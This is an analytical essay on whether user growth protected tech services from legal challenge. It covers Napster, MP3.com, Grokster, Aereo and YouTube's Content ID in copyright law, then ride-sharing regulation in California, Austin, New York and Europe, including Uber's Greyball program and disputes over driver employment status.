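Having many users did not guarantee that a service would survive a legal challenge. Google's search engine and Sony's video recorder each had millions of users before a court ruled on them, and both survived, but the file-sharing service Napster had tens of millions when it closed in 2001. YouTube also grew partly on unlicensed music and television clips, and it is now one of the largest music services in the world. Its popularity helped it find a rich owner and strike deals with copyright holders, but it won in court under a statute that applied regardless of how many users it had.

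### Napster's index

Shawn Fanning, a student in Boston, wrote Napster so that his roommate could swap music, and launched it with Sean Parker in June 1999. It worked with MP3 files, which take up as little as a tenth of the space of the same music on a compact disc. When a user logged on, the program sent the names of the MP3s in a folder on her computer to Napster's servers, which added them to an index. Another user could search the index by song title and choose a file from the results. The servers then gave her internet address to his computer, which copied the song directly from her computer. When she logged off, the servers removed her file names from the index. Napster never stored the songs, but users could not find each other's files without its index.

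In *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2000), Chief Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in northern California drew on internal documents to describe Napster's strategy, which was to attract a large user base first and make money from it later. Each new member brought more music, which attracted more members, and the company expected 75 million users by the end of 2000. It had no revenue, yet Patel put its value at $60 million to $80 million, partly because of its users. Eighteen record companies had sued in December 1999. Five months later the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad paid $13 million for a fifth of the business.

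Napster's lawyers argued that the service, like the video recorder, had substantial lawful uses. They said users could sample songs before buying them, reach music they already owned from a second computer, and discover new artists who had agreed to share their work. Patel thought these uses amounted to very little. A statistician working for the record companies sampled 1,150 files and found that copyright holders owned or administered at least 87 per cent of them. Napster's list of "new artists" included established stars such as Britney Spears and Nirvana, and the other artists on it accounted for 14 of the sampled files. Anyone who wanted to play their own music at the office would have had to leave their home computer online, where strangers could download from it.

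On 26 July 2000 Judge Patel ordered Napster to stop helping users copy the record companies' music. The order did not take effect while Napster appealed, but in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) the Ninth Circuit upheld most of it. The judges reasoned that people who taped a television programme usually kept the copy at home, whereas Napster's users offered theirs to everyone on the network. Napster then had to block songs that copyright owners identified. It went offline in July 2001, when its filters were still letting some of those songs through, and the free service never reopened.

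In February 2001 Napster tried to end its legal trouble by offering the record companies $1 billion over five years for licences, but they refused. They had been preparing to sell downloads themselves, and Universal alone had spent millions of dollars on a system for this. A free service that let users keep songs permanently would have undercut those sales.

Napster's users could do little to protect it, because it depended on servers that one company could switch off. By contrast, a ruling against Sony would have stopped sales of new video recorders but left millions of old ones working in people's homes. Users who lost Napster soon found similar programs, so they had less reason to complain to Congress.

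In 2003 record companies and music publishers sued two of Napster's backers, Hummer Winblad and Bertelsmann, the German media group that owned the BMG labels. Bertelsmann had lent Napster more than $80 million to turn it into a licensed service, and the plaintiffs argued that this money had kept an infringing service running. Bertelsmann settled before trial, paying $60 million to Universal and $130 million to the publishers. Napster's growth had attracted the money, and the lawsuits showed later investors that they could lose far more than they put in.

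### MP3.com and the price of a copied disc

MP3.com looked more respectable than Napster. In January 2000 it launched a service that let people listen to their own CDs over the internet from any computer. Customers briefly put a disc in the drive to prove they had it. They didn't have to upload the music, because MP3.com had already bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers.

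Universal sued within weeks. MP3.com argued that it only let people play music they owned in another place, as the Betamax had let them watch a programme at another time. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the comparison because MP3.com had made the copies itself, and in September 2000 he set damages at $25,000 for each Universal disc it had copied. The total was roughly $118 million by MP3.com's count of about 4,700 discs, and could have reached $250 million by Universal's higher count. MP3.com had raised more than $370 million when it went public in 1999, so unlike Napster it could pay. It settled with Universal for $53.4 million, and Universal's parent company bought it in 2001.

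MP3.com's founder, Michael Robertson, later started the storage service MP3tunes. Listeners would hardly have noticed the difference between the two, but MP3tunes' customers uploaded their own files. That brought its main feature, storage, within the statutory safe harbor, and a judge allowed it in 2011.

### Grokster and the limits of the Sony rule

The companies that followed Napster tried to avoid its mistake by designing software that needed no central server to handle searches. Grokster's program spread the index across some of its users' computers, and StreamCast's Morpheus could pass a search from one user's machine to the next, so neither company could know which files people were copying. Two lower courts ruled for them because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know of particular infringements at a time when they could have acted.

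In *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned those rulings. It held that anyone who distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses. The Sony rule had stopped courts from inferring intent merely because a company sold a product that it knew some people would use to infringe. After Grokster, the rule no longer protected a company when other evidence showed that it had wanted the infringement.

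The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, also quotes a StreamCast executive who wanted to be ready to capture Napster's 32 million users when a court shut it down. StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote that "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would get the company into the news. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast had blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring its network. Both companies sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more. The Court said that neither the advertising nor the failure to filter would have been enough evidence by itself.

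Users had downloaded more than 100 million copies of the two programs. That number counted against the companies, whereas the number of Betamax owners had, if anything, helped Sony. Justice David Souter called the probable scale of infringement "staggering". He saw a powerful argument for letting copyright owners sue the distributors, because suing so many people individually was unrealistic.

The justices did not settle how much lawful use is "substantial". The studios wanted the Sony rule to exclude any product that people used mainly to infringe, and pointed out that almost 90 per cent of the files on one network were copyrighted. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with two colleagues, thought Grokster's evidence of lawful use was too weak for the company to win without a trial. Justice Stephen Breyer, also with two colleagues, thought 10 per cent was enough, because copyright owners had authorised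 only about 9 per cent of Betamax recording.

Grokster closed in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million. Rosenblatt and Singer report that most of its rivals shut down after the record industry sent them warning letters. LimeWire kept operating until a judge closed it in 2010, and then paid $105 million. iMesh settled early, blocked copyrighted songs and sold licensed copies for 99 cents, but it never became popular because its users had come for free music.

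Grokster would still lose under the narrower test that the Supreme Court set in *Cox* in March 2026, because it induced its users to infringe. Napster probably would too, since it wrote in an internal document that it was "not just making pirated music available but also pushing demand". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court declined to review the separate rule against profiting from infringement that a company could have stopped, which Napster had also broken.

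### Aereo: a service built to fit a ruling

Aereo sold live broadcast television over the internet from 2012 without paying the broadcasters. It designed its equipment to try to stay within the law. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo's servers reserved one of thousands of dime-sized antennas for her until the programme ended. They tuned the antenna to the channel, saved a copy of the broadcast in a folder for her alone, and began streaming it to her a few seconds later. If two people wanted the same programme, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies.

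This duplication came from a 2008 appeals court decision about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its central computers instead of on a box at home. Copyright owners control public performances of their work but not private ones. Cablevision stored a separate copy for each customer, and the Second Circuit held that playing back such a copy was private because only one person could receive it. Aereo applied this reasoning to live television. When the Second Circuit refused to reconsider Aereo's case in 2013, Judge Denny Chin complained that the company could stream the Super Bowl to 50,000 subscribers and claim that these were 50,000 private performances.

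The earlier panel's majority had accepted Aereo's argument. According to the National Law Review, they held that technical architecture matters and noted that other companies also designed their systems to avoid liability. Chin dissented, writing that there was no sound engineering reason to use thousands of small antennas instead of one large one. In a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Affirms Judge Nathan's Denial of Television Networks' Motion*, he called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" meant to exploit a loophole.

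The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in June 2014. Justice Breyer's opinion (available from the World Intellectual Property Organization) relied on the history of cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that companies carrying broadcast signals to homes by cable did not "perform" the programmes and owed nothing for them. Congress overturned both decisions in 1976 and gave cable companies a compulsory licence. Breyer thought Aereo was doing what those companies had done. He reasoned that neither subscribers nor broadcasters would notice how many antennas it used, and that if the antennas made a legal difference, any cable company could have stopped paying by installing small ones. He limited the ruling to services like cable and left remote storage for another case.

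Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that Aereo's subscribers chose what to watch and its equipment responded automatically. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that also gave its customers library cards. He accepted that Aereo might be liable for helping its subscribers to infringe, but that claim was not before the Court. He called the majority's test "looks-like-cable-TV" and predicted that it would cause years of confusion.

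Aereo suspended its service three days after the decision. It then asked for the compulsory licence that cable companies have, reasonably arguing that the Court had just compared it to one. The Copyright Office refused, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Aereo had fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013, so it is a poor test of whether size protects a company. Early cable is a better test, because by 1976 cable systems reached about 10 million homes and had won twice in the Supreme Court. Congress made them pay but let them keep operating.

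### The shield YouTube used

YouTube opened to the public in May 2005. One of its early hits was a comedy rap from *Saturday Night Live* that several users had posted without permission. By November 2006, when Google completed its purchase of the company for $1.65 billion, YouTube had an estimated 50 million users and carried almost half of all video traffic on the internet.

Congress had written the safe harbor for services like this one in 1998, before any of them existed in that form. It works through an exchange of messages:

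1. The service names an agent to receive complaints.
2. A copyright owner who finds an infringing item sends the agent a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy.
3. The service promptly removes the item and tells the person who uploaded it.
4. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
5. Unless the owner then goes to court, the service restores the item within 14 business days.

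The service loses protection if it knows of a particular infringing item, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, and leaves the item up. It can also lose protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But it has no duty to search for infringing material. The safe harbor is therefore an opt-out rule, like robots.txt, except that owners have to object to each copy separately.

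Napster had also claimed the safe harbor, relying on the version for companies that merely carry data. Patel refused because Napster's design had songs travel between users over the internet and never through its own system. YouTube kept every video on its servers, and Congress had specifically protected storage for users.

### Warner, Content ID and Viacom

In September 2006, a few weeks before Google agreed to buy YouTube, Warner Music signed a licensing deal with it. Warner supplied its catalogue, and software calculated a "fingerprint" of each recording, a set of numbers that stays much the same when the sound is compressed or noisy. When a user uploaded a video containing a Warner song, the software could recognise the song, and YouTube could sell higher-priced advertising next to the video and share the income with Warner. Rosenblatt and Singer say the deal became the model for many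 others and helped persuade Google to buy YouTube.

YouTube developed this into its own system, Content ID, which it introduced in 2007. Qualifying copyright owners submit reference copies, and the system compares every new upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track how many people watch it, or leave it up and take a share of the advertising revenue. YouTube has always maintained that it does this by choice, since the law required it to respond to notices but not to look for matches.

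In February 2007 Viacom, which owned MTV and the Paramount film studio, sent YouTube a notice covering about 100,000 clips, and YouTube took down nearly all of them by the next working day. In March Viacom sued for $1 billion, arguing that YouTube had knowingly built its audience on stolen programmes. Some of the evidence resembled that used against Napster. YouTube employees had estimated that copyrighted material featured in 75 to 80 per cent of what people watched on the site, though some of it was there with permission.

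The trial judge, Louis Stanton, ruled for YouTube in 2010. He held that general knowledge of widespread infringement was not enough to lose the safe harbor, and that the company had to know about particular clips. Viacom appealed, and in 2012 the Second Circuit agreed with this test but sent the case back because some emails suggested that YouTube's staff had known about particular clips. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013. Viacom admitted that it could not show which of its clips the staff had known about, and he held that the statute made this the copyright owner's job, however many clips there were. The companies settled in 2014.

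YouTube's size helped it because the site had so many clips that it was nearly impossible to prove employees knew about any particular one. Viacom had also limited its claims to the period before May 2008, by which time YouTube was using Content ID, a system it had adopted voluntarily. Content ID had ended the dispute over new clips five years before Stanton's final ruling.

### How Europe wrote Content ID into law

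The record industry was unhappy with how much YouTube paid it. A company such as Spotify needs a licence before it can offer a song, whereas YouTube already has the song because a user uploaded it. An owner who dislikes YouTube's terms can only ask for each copy to be removed. Owners described its offers as "take it or leave it", and royalties were much lower than those from subscription services, a difference the industry's international trade body called the "value gap".

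Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive was an attempt to close it. The European Commission's 2016 proposal mentioned "effective content recognition technologies", of which Content ID was the best-known example. After large protests against "upload filters", legislators removed the phrase but kept most of the substance. Under the final text, a large service that hosts users' uploads is itself communicating them to the public and needs permission. Without permission, it is liable unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works for which owners have supplied the necessary information, and has also removed items on notice and tried to stop them from reappearing. At YouTube's scale, a service can hardly meet these conditions without comparing uploads with reference files.

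So a practice that YouTube had adopted voluntarily, and for profit, became a legal standard for its competitors. YouTube still campaigned against Article 17. It accepted video matching, but the article would make it liable if it failed to agree terms with copyright owners, which strengthened the owners' position in negotiations. Legislators recognised that few companies could afford such a system, so services less than three years old with an annual turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

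Rosenblatt and Singer report that in Europe the article has mainly led to higher royalties in the licences that YouTube and similar services signed around that time, and that it has also led to new deals in India and elsewhere. The size of the effect is uncertain because their evidence comes largely from the music publishers' trade body, which had lobbied for the change.

Similar proposals failed in the United States. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that court rulings had shifted the 1998 safe harbor in favor of online services. A draft bill in 2021 would have replaced notice and takedown with "notice and staydown", requiring services to block any work an owner had already complained about. The SMART Copyright Act of 2022 would have let the Copyright Office choose technical measures for services to accommodate, and its supporters had systems like Content ID in mind. Technology companies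 opposed both bills, and critics objected that the staydown proposal was unclear and would force every website to filter everything.

American platforms also had a statute and, after *Viacom*, a court ruling on their side, so Congress would have had to take away existing protection. In Europe the courts had not yet decided whether a platform itself communicates its users' uploads to the public, and the largest platforms were American companies with less support among legislators. The explanation based on political support is a guess, but it fits the American record on radio royalties, where the side with more local support has usually won.

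### What separated YouTube from the others

| Service | Statutory shield | Lawful use | Money for copyright owners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Claimed, but did not fit | Very little | $1 billion offer, refused | Closed 2001 |
| MP3.com | None for its own copies | Customers owned the discs | Damages and settlements | Sold 2001 |
| Grokster | None | Perhaps a tenth of files | None | Closed 2005 |
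| Aereo | None | Disputed | None | Closed 2014 |
| YouTube | Hosting safe harbor | Millions of home-made videos | Share of advertising | Survived |

The obvious objection to crediting growth for YouTube's court victory is that YouTube won on the statute. Stanton did not consider how many people would miss the site, and a video service with a thousand users would have had the same defence. Napster's loss, despite its enormous audience, supports the same objection.

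The statute's safe harbor did not spare Veoh, a smaller video site, the cost of defending itself in court. Universal Music sued Veoh and three of its investors in 2007. Veoh removed clips when notified and used fingerprinting software, and it won on the safe harbor in the trial court and on appeal. But it spent heavily on the case and filed for bankruptcy in February 2010, before the appeal court ruled. Google had reportedly spent about $100 million on the Viacom suit by that year. YouTube's audience had led Google to buy the site, and Google then paid for its defence.

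YouTube's audience also gave copyright owners a reason to bargain. Warner signed when YouTube was still a start-up, because YouTube could offer it a share of advertising income from videos that fans were already posting. CD sales had been falling for years and the labels were looking for new revenue, so closing YouTube would have cost them a growing source of income. Napster had an audience of similar size, but the labels lost little by closing it, because it earned nothing from its users and people who had downloaded a song had less reason to buy it.

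## Ride-sharing: operating first and changing the law afterwards

Uber, Lyft and SideCar began carrying passengers in San Francisco between 2010 and 2012 without the statutory protection that YouTube had as it grew, and the existing rules were mostly against them. Yet California legalised paid rides in private cars in September 2013, only 15 months after SideCar's launch. By contrast, the music disputes that Rosenblatt and Singer timed all lasted at least eight years.

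The ride-sharing companies also faced a different kind of opponent than Napster did. Record labels could sue Napster for damages and had no reason to care how popular it was, while the public officials who do most taxi enforcement answer to politicians who need votes.

### Taxis, limousines and the gap between them

Most large American cities capped the number of taxis during the Great Depression, to protect drivers from many new competitors. Cities issue a fixed number of permits, called medallions, and usually set the fares too. In San Francisco, a 1978 ballot measure reserved medallions for working drivers, who could not sell them, and the wait for one grew to between 12 and 15 years. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017) cites a 2001 report that people who phoned for a taxi had only a 40 per cent chance of getting one. A later study found that 46 per cent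 of the taxis sent out took more than half an hour to arrive.

California's cities regulate taxis, but the state regulates limousines through the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). A limousine driver needs a state permit instead of a medallion, and every trip must be arranged in advance, so the driver may not pick up people who hail the car from the kerb. Before smartphones, this rule kept the two services distinct. With an app, a passenger could arrange a limousine two minutes in advance, which felt much like hailing a taxi.

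State law also exempted carpools from the permit rules if the driver was making the trip for some other purpose, the ride was work-related, and profit was not the main aim. Lyft and SideCar based their legal argument on this exemption.

### California, 2010 to 2013

Uber launched in San Francisco in June 2010 as UberCab, an app for booking limousines whose drivers already had state permits. In October the CPUC and the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, ordered it to stop. According to VentureBeat, their main complaints were that the company had no carrier permit of its own, charged by the mile and collected a fee. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating, while its chief executive, Ryan Graves, promised "a very cooperative approach".

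Accounts differ on what happened to the order. According to *Design Thinking* (2017), an article in a Georgetown law journal, Uber's lawyers persuaded the CPUC that the company was a referral service, like a travel-booking site, and the commission let it keep operating. Flores and Rayle found no sign that the CPUC ever tried to enforce the order, and suggest that Uber was small and had a good case. Flores and Rayle's account seems more likely, because the commission fined Uber two years later for operating without authority.

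SideCar and Lyft went much further in 2012 by letting people without commercial licences drive passengers in their own cars. Executives at both companies had studied the rules, consulted the regulators and concluded that the business could not survive if it complied. SideCar launched in June and Lyft in August, both without permits. To fit the carpool exemption, they asked passengers for "suggested donations" instead of fares. SideCar also made passengers enter a destination so it could argue that drivers were already heading that way.

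Officials didn't believe any of this. Christiane Hayashi, who oversaw taxis at the SFMTA, recalled Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer admitting to her that the service was not ridesharing. The law was therefore less unsettled than it was for home taping or web search, where informed people honestly disagreed about it. The regulators thought the rule was clear, but it was much less certain whether anyone would enforce it or whether the state would replace it.

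Uber first responded by asking the CPUC to shut down its new rivals. In July 2012 Uber added a cheaper option, uberX, which used hybrid cars. Flores and Rayle treat this as the start of Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, but Uber's own documents suggest that service began in 2013. After the commission fined it, Uber (2012) insisted that every provider it worked with in California had a state licence.

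In November 2012 the CPUC fined Lyft, SideCar and Uber $20,000 each. The CPUC (2012) accused them of having no proof of accident insurance or workers' compensation on file, and of failing to test drivers for drugs or enrol them in a scheme that reports traffic convictions. The companies kept operating. The commission began writing new rules in December, and at the end of January 2013 it signed interim agreements with Lyft's parent company and then with Uber. The CPUC (2013) suspended its order and fine against Uber in return for proof of insurance, driving-record checks and national criminal checks. Some of these terms would apply only "when and if" Uber used unlicensed drivers, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

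The SFMTA called the interim agreements "a weakened halfway form" of limousine regulation. Uber took its agreement as permission and, according to PYMNTS, announced that rides with unlicensed drivers were now legal and that it would soon offer them. Lyft expanded to Los Angeles.

The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety*, issued in September 2013, rejected most of the companies' legal arguments. Uber had claimed to be a software company, and had argued that Google did not become an electricity utility by offering an app that showed people their power use. The commissioners replied that Google took no money from those customers, whereas Uber collected the fare and kept a share. On Lyft's and SideCar's donations, they cited a 1965 ruling that a skating rink owner needed a permit even to carry customers free, because the rides brought him business.

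The commissioners decided that the companies were passenger carriers under existing law, then used their general powers to create a new category for them. A transportation network company uses an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their personal vehicles. The company needs a state permit, but its drivers do not. The commissioners also accepted that app rides were arranged in advance, because a passenger has to install the app and enter a location first. That kept the rides out of the taxi category and away from city control. The rules did not limit the number of cars or set fares. socalTECH (2013) reported that Los Angeles and other cities were still disputing the state's authority when the rules came out.

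Flores and Rayle credit two officials with most of this outcome. Mayor Ed Lee's office held back the city's regulators and steered the issue to the state, where the CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, led the work on the new category. Both wanted to help technology firms, and both knew how bad the taxis were. Taxi drivers gave the law professor Veena Dubal a less flattering account. In her *Rule-Making as Structural Violence*, one driver points out that an early backer of Lee had also invested in Lyft and Uber, and calls the process "graft". The two accounts are compatible, since Lee could have believed in the industry while receiving support from one of its investors.

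### The company that held back

In April 2013 Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick published a policy paper explaining why the company would start using unlicensed drivers. Uber (2013) described the approach of its rivals Lyft and SideCar as "quite aggressive". It thought they were betting that Uber would be too wary to follow them and that regulators would not act before the services had a critical mass of supporters. Uber said it had stayed out of this competition "to its own disadvantage".

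Uber then announced a rule for deciding which cities to enter. If a competitor had operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat that as "tacit approval" and launch its own service. If officials had enforced the law clearly and consistently within the 30 days, it would stay out. In every city it entered, Uber promised $1 million of insurance per incident and stricter background checks than local taxi rules required.

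The record supports Uber's description of itself as the reluctant party, though any company has obvious reasons to describe itself that way. Uber had complained to the CPUC about its rivals, and its January agreement treated unlicensed drivers as a future possibility. It stopped holding back because another firm's growth had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The 30-day test resembles the search engines' opt-out rule, except that officials, not website owners, had to act to refuse. Refusing was harder for a city, which had to find the drivers, gather evidence and bring cases within a month, than for a website owner, who needed only two lines of text.

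Uber did not keep its promise to stay out of cities that enforced their rules. It had named Austin and Philadelphia as cities that had enforced theirs aggressively, but by the end of 2014 it was offering rides with unlicensed drivers in both.

SideCar was first, but it stopped carrying passengers at the end of 2015. Uber overtook a company that had taken the early legal risk, as JVC had in video recorders.

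### From company practice to state law

The commissioners wrote that they had based the 2013 rules partly on the interim agreements and partly on existing limousine rules. The companies already did much of what the rules required. When the draft appeared in July, Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) welcomed safeguards like those uberX had used "from the start".

| Matter | Practice before the rules | California's 2013 rule |
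|---|---|---|
| Accident insurance | Uber's policy: $1 million per incident | $1 million per incident |
| Drivers' records | Interim agreements: criminal and driving checks | The same, with a list of disqualifying convictions from the past seven years |
| Fares | The company sets them in the app | No control over the level |
| Proof of booking | The app's own record | The app's record counts as a waybill |

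The commission added duties of its own, including a 19-point vehicle inspection, driver training, annual reports on where drivers had refused trips, and a ban on discrimination. In its *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013), the SFMTA objected mainly that the state was leaving the companies to enforce critical safety rules. The companies screened their own drivers and arranged the inspections. The state also depended on them for information. In January 2016 the CPUC (2016) held an Uber subsidiary in contempt and fined it $7.6 million for not reporting its data fully or on time.

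Other states copied California. Colorado's governor signed the first ride-sharing statute in June 2014. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco*, a draft case study by Flores Dewey and Rayle (2016), reports that 22 states had adopted rules based on California's example by July 2015. By the middle of 2017, nearly every state had a ride-sharing law.

California's rules at first left a serious gap in insurance. They required cover for drivers "while they are providing TNC [transportation network company] services", a phrase that did not clearly include waiting for a request. Drivers' own insurers commonly refused claims from commercial driving. On New Year's Eve 2013 an Uber driver in San Francisco hit a family at a crossing and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. He had the app open but had no passenger and had not accepted a request. Uber said its insurance did not apply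 because he was not providing its service at the time.

In March 2014, under pressure after a child's death, Uber extended its insurance to waiting drivers whose own policies would not pay. The new cover was far lower than its cover during trips, at $50,000 for each person injured, $100,000 for each accident and $25,000 for property. Later that year California passed a statute that set insurance requirements for each stage of a driver's work. In March 2015 Uber, Lyft and several large insurers agreed on a model bill for other states. It required the same amounts as Uber's cover while a driver waited, and $1 million from accepting a request until the passenger got out. Many legislatures adopted the bill, and within about two years the amounts Uber had chosen for waiting drivers were the legal minimum in much of the country.

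### Austin's vote and the Texas legislature

In December 2015 Austin's city council voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-sharing drivers. Uber and Lyft already ran background checks using drivers' names and argued that fingerprinting would discourage people who only wanted to drive a few hours a week. They gathered enough signatures to force a referendum and spent more than $8 million on it. On 7 May 2016 voters kept the council's rule by 56 per cent to 44, and both companies stopped serving the city two days later. *Design Thinking* points out that Uber had the money to do without Austin's revenue.

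Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting took over, including a non-profit called RideAustin. A year later the Texas legislature gave the state sole authority to regulate ride-sharing and required only name-based background checks. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin as soon as the governor signed the bill in May 2017.

Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, was common in ride-sharing, and AI developers have since sought it against state AI laws. In 2018 the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights and opposes preemption, counted about 40 states that had overridden local ride-sharing rules to some degree. Preemption suited the companies because they could lobby one legislature instead of dozens of councils. Cities lost the power to decide for themselves, even after a public vote, as in Austin.

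### Regulatory entrepreneurship

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses Uber as its main example of a company whose plan depends on changing the law. Companies have long lobbied, but mostly to protect businesses that were already legal. Carmakers that fought fuel-efficiency rules, for example, could already sell cars legally.

Pollman and Barry describe companies that start work in a legal grey area or simply break the law, and try to grow "too big to ban" before officials respond. If officials do respond, the companies ask their users to pressure them. The companies also use ordinary lobbyists.

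In 2015, for example, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of Uber's fleet. Uber offered free rides to a protest at City Hall and added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which always predicted a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and directed users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, according to an earlier draft of the article (Barry and Pollman, 2016). The mayor dropped the plan that July.

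Pollman and Barry argue that the strategy works best for well-funded start-ups that can grow quickly and appeal to a broad public. It also helps if they face state or local laws and can fight in politics instead of in court. Ride-sharing companies met all of these conditions and could expand without buying cars.

Kang argues in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that popularity helps a company only against governments, because a competitor with the right to sue doesn't care about the company's customers. American taxi companies did sue Uber, but courts dismissed most of their attempts to make cities enforce taxi rules. When Texas taxi firms sued over Uber's safety advertising, the judge in *Greater Houston Transportation Company v. Uber Technologies* (2016) treated the slogan "Background checks you can trust" as puffery, meaning it was too vague to be false. Kang's point helps explain why Napster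 failed despite having tens of millions of users, while Lyft survived with only the users it had gained in a few months.

### Greyball and the Uber Files

In March 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to avoid inspectors. The program identified people who were probably officials and kept them from getting rides, including in Portland, Oregon, where Uber had launched without permission. Uber said it had designed Greyball to block people who violated its terms of service, and promised to stop using it against regulators. The US Justice Department opened an investigation.

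In July 2022, *The Guardian* and a consortium of journalists reported on the Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 documents from 2013 to 2017. In some messages, executives acknowledged that the service was illegal in several countries. Others were about private meetings with ministers and a way to cut off access to company data during police raids. Uber replied that it would not make excuses for past behaviour that did not match its present values.

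The two disclosures make it hard to believe that Uber was merely unsure of the law in every city it entered. They also weaken the 30-day test, since a company that hides from inspectors cannot fairly treat the absence of enforcement as approval. But they came too late to affect Uber's legal status in most of the United States. Similar messages decided the *Grokster* case because the judges had to determine what the companies intended, whereas a legislature could decide whether to license ride-sharing without determining intent.

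### Where growth did not protect Uber

Uber's European service with unlicensed drivers, UberPop, mostly failed. A 2014 French law banned it, and Uber suspended it in July 2015 after violent taxi protests and the arrest of two executives. The Mercatus Center's *Innovating Ancient Ride-Hail Regulation* noted in early 2016 that the executives were about to stand trial in Paris. A court there later fined them and the company. Dutch regulators refused to legalise UberPop, and Uber closed it in the Netherlands too.

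In Germany and Spain, taxi businesses challenged Uber under unfair competition law. A taxi group won a nationwide ban in a Frankfurt court in 2015. In Barcelona, a taxi association's case led the court to ask the EU Court of Justice whether Uber was a digital intermediary, which would have limited how far national governments could restrict it. The EU court ruled in December 2017 that Uber provided transport, partly because it had decisive influence over the conditions in which its drivers worked. The CPUC had rejected a similar argument four years earlier. But California then created a new category for the service, while most of western Europe made Uber use licensed drivers. Private lawsuits in Europe had roughly the effect that Kang predicts.

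In August 2018, New York's city council reversed its earlier position and froze new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. It also authorised minimum pay for app drivers. The city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, traffic was slowing, and several drivers had killed themselves. Uber campaigned against the freeze, as it had in 2015, but this time it lost, even though it had far more customers. Its growth had contributed to the drivers' complaints, and they had organised in support of the freeze.

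### Are the drivers employees?

The rules that legalised ride-sharing left open whether the drivers were employees. The companies treated them as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. In 2019 California passed a law that presumed workers were employees unless the hiring company proved otherwise. The company had to show, among other things, that the work lay outside its usual business, which was hard for Uber to show about driving passengers. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold.

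The companies had meanwhile put their own law on the ballot. Proposition 22 kept app drivers as contractors but guaranteed them 120 per cent of the local minimum wage, a contribution towards health insurance and some money for expenses. The wage guarantee covers only the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, so waiting is unpaid. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, and about 59 per cent of voters approved the measure in November 2020. The legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

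Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 in court, arguing that a ballot measure could not restrict the full power the state constitution gave the legislature over compensation for injured workers. A trial judge agreed in 2021, but in July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure, ruling that voters share that power. In 2025, a negotiated deal allowed drivers to unionise while remaining contractors. In the same deal, the state cut the insurance that companies must carry against accidents caused by uninsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 a person.

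The British outcome was less favourable to Uber. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers", a status between employee and contractor that carries rights to a minimum wage and holiday pay. The judges stressed that Uber set the fares and contract terms. They also held that working time began when a driver logged on and was ready to accept trips. This includes time spent waiting for trips, which Proposition 22 leaves out.

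The European Union adopted a platform work directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires them to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise. Each country defines those facts under its own law, so a driver's status could still differ between countries. The cost of ride-sharing labour remains unsettled in much of the world, more than a decade after California legalised the service.

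### Benefits and harms

Cohen, Hahn, Hall, Levitt and Metcalfe estimated in a 2016 paper that American uberX passengers got $6.8 billion of value in 2015 beyond their fares, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent. They used data from almost 50 million uberX sessions. Uber multiplies its fares when demand is high, and at that time it rounded the multiplier to one decimal place. A passenger with a calculated rate of 1.249 saw 1.2, while another at 1.251 saw 1.3, although conditions were practically identical. The economists compared how many people on each side of such a cutoff requested a ride to estimate what riders would have paid.

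One of the economists worked for Uber, and outsiders cannot easily check its data. The method is convincing for small price changes but less reliable for the total, because people who need a ride immediately behave differently from people who have had years to adapt to a city without Uber. The estimate also covers only passengers.

Researchers disagree about how ride-sharing affects traffic deaths. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared American cities before and after ride-sharing arrived, which happened at different times in different cities, and found about 3 per cent more traffic deaths and fatal accidents afterwards. Extra cars on the road would explain a rise. Anderson and Davis objected in 2021 that launch dates are a poor measure of how many people use a service. Using Uber's monthly trip data for individual neighbourhoods, they found that ride-sharing had reduced traffic deaths by 4 per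 cent overall and alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 per cent. They found no consistent effect when they used launch dates instead.

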